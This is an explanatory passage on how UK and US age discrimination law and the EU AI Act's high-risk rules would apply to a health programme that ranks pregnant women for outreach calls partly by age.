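In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 has banned age discrimination against adults in services and public functions since October 2012, with no general exemption for health care. A provider may still treat age groups differently if it can show that this is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The Act does not allow that defence for direct discrimination by race or sex. Reaching mothers at higher medical risk would probably count as a legitimate aim, but an age rule would be harder to justify as proportionate if the programme could have used the mothers' medical records instead. Public bodies must also consider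 how such decisions affect equality, which is another reason to write down why the priority exists.

The US Age Discrimination Act of 1975 covers programmes that receive federal money and protects people of any age. It allows a programme to take age into account where this is reasonably necessary for its normal operation or for an objective set by statute. Regulations from the federal health department explain when that exception applies:

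1. The programme uses age as a stand-in for some other characteristic.
2. It has to measure that characteristic in order to operate normally or meet the statutory objective.
3. Age is a reasonable measure of it.
4. Measuring it directly for each person would be impractical.

A planner who used age as a proxy for distance from a clinic would probably fail the fourth condition if she had the women's addresses. The regulations presume that special benefits for children or the elderly are necessary, but she could not rely on that presumption, because a pregnant woman of 36 is older than most of the other patients but isn't elderly.

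### Triage systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Organisations that build or use high-risk systems must meet requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Many public bodies must also assess how a system would affect fundamental rights before using it.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this class of systems. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

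A phone programme may fall under another high-risk category, access to essential public services, even though it is not emergency triage. The examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page include a system that allocates limited hours of home care. A system that only identifies people in need of preventive care falls outside this category, provided that nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them. A European health authority that ranked mothers for calls could not rely on that exception, because the solver's purpose is to rank them. It could still argue that the calls are not an essential service, or that a simple solver is not an AI system under the Act.

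These examples accompany draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026. Its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gave 23 July as the last day for comments before formal adoption, so the final text may differ. Even if the authority's system counted as high-risk, the Act would not specify how much weight to give age. The authority would have to document and supervise the system, and justify the weight under whatever discrimination law applied.
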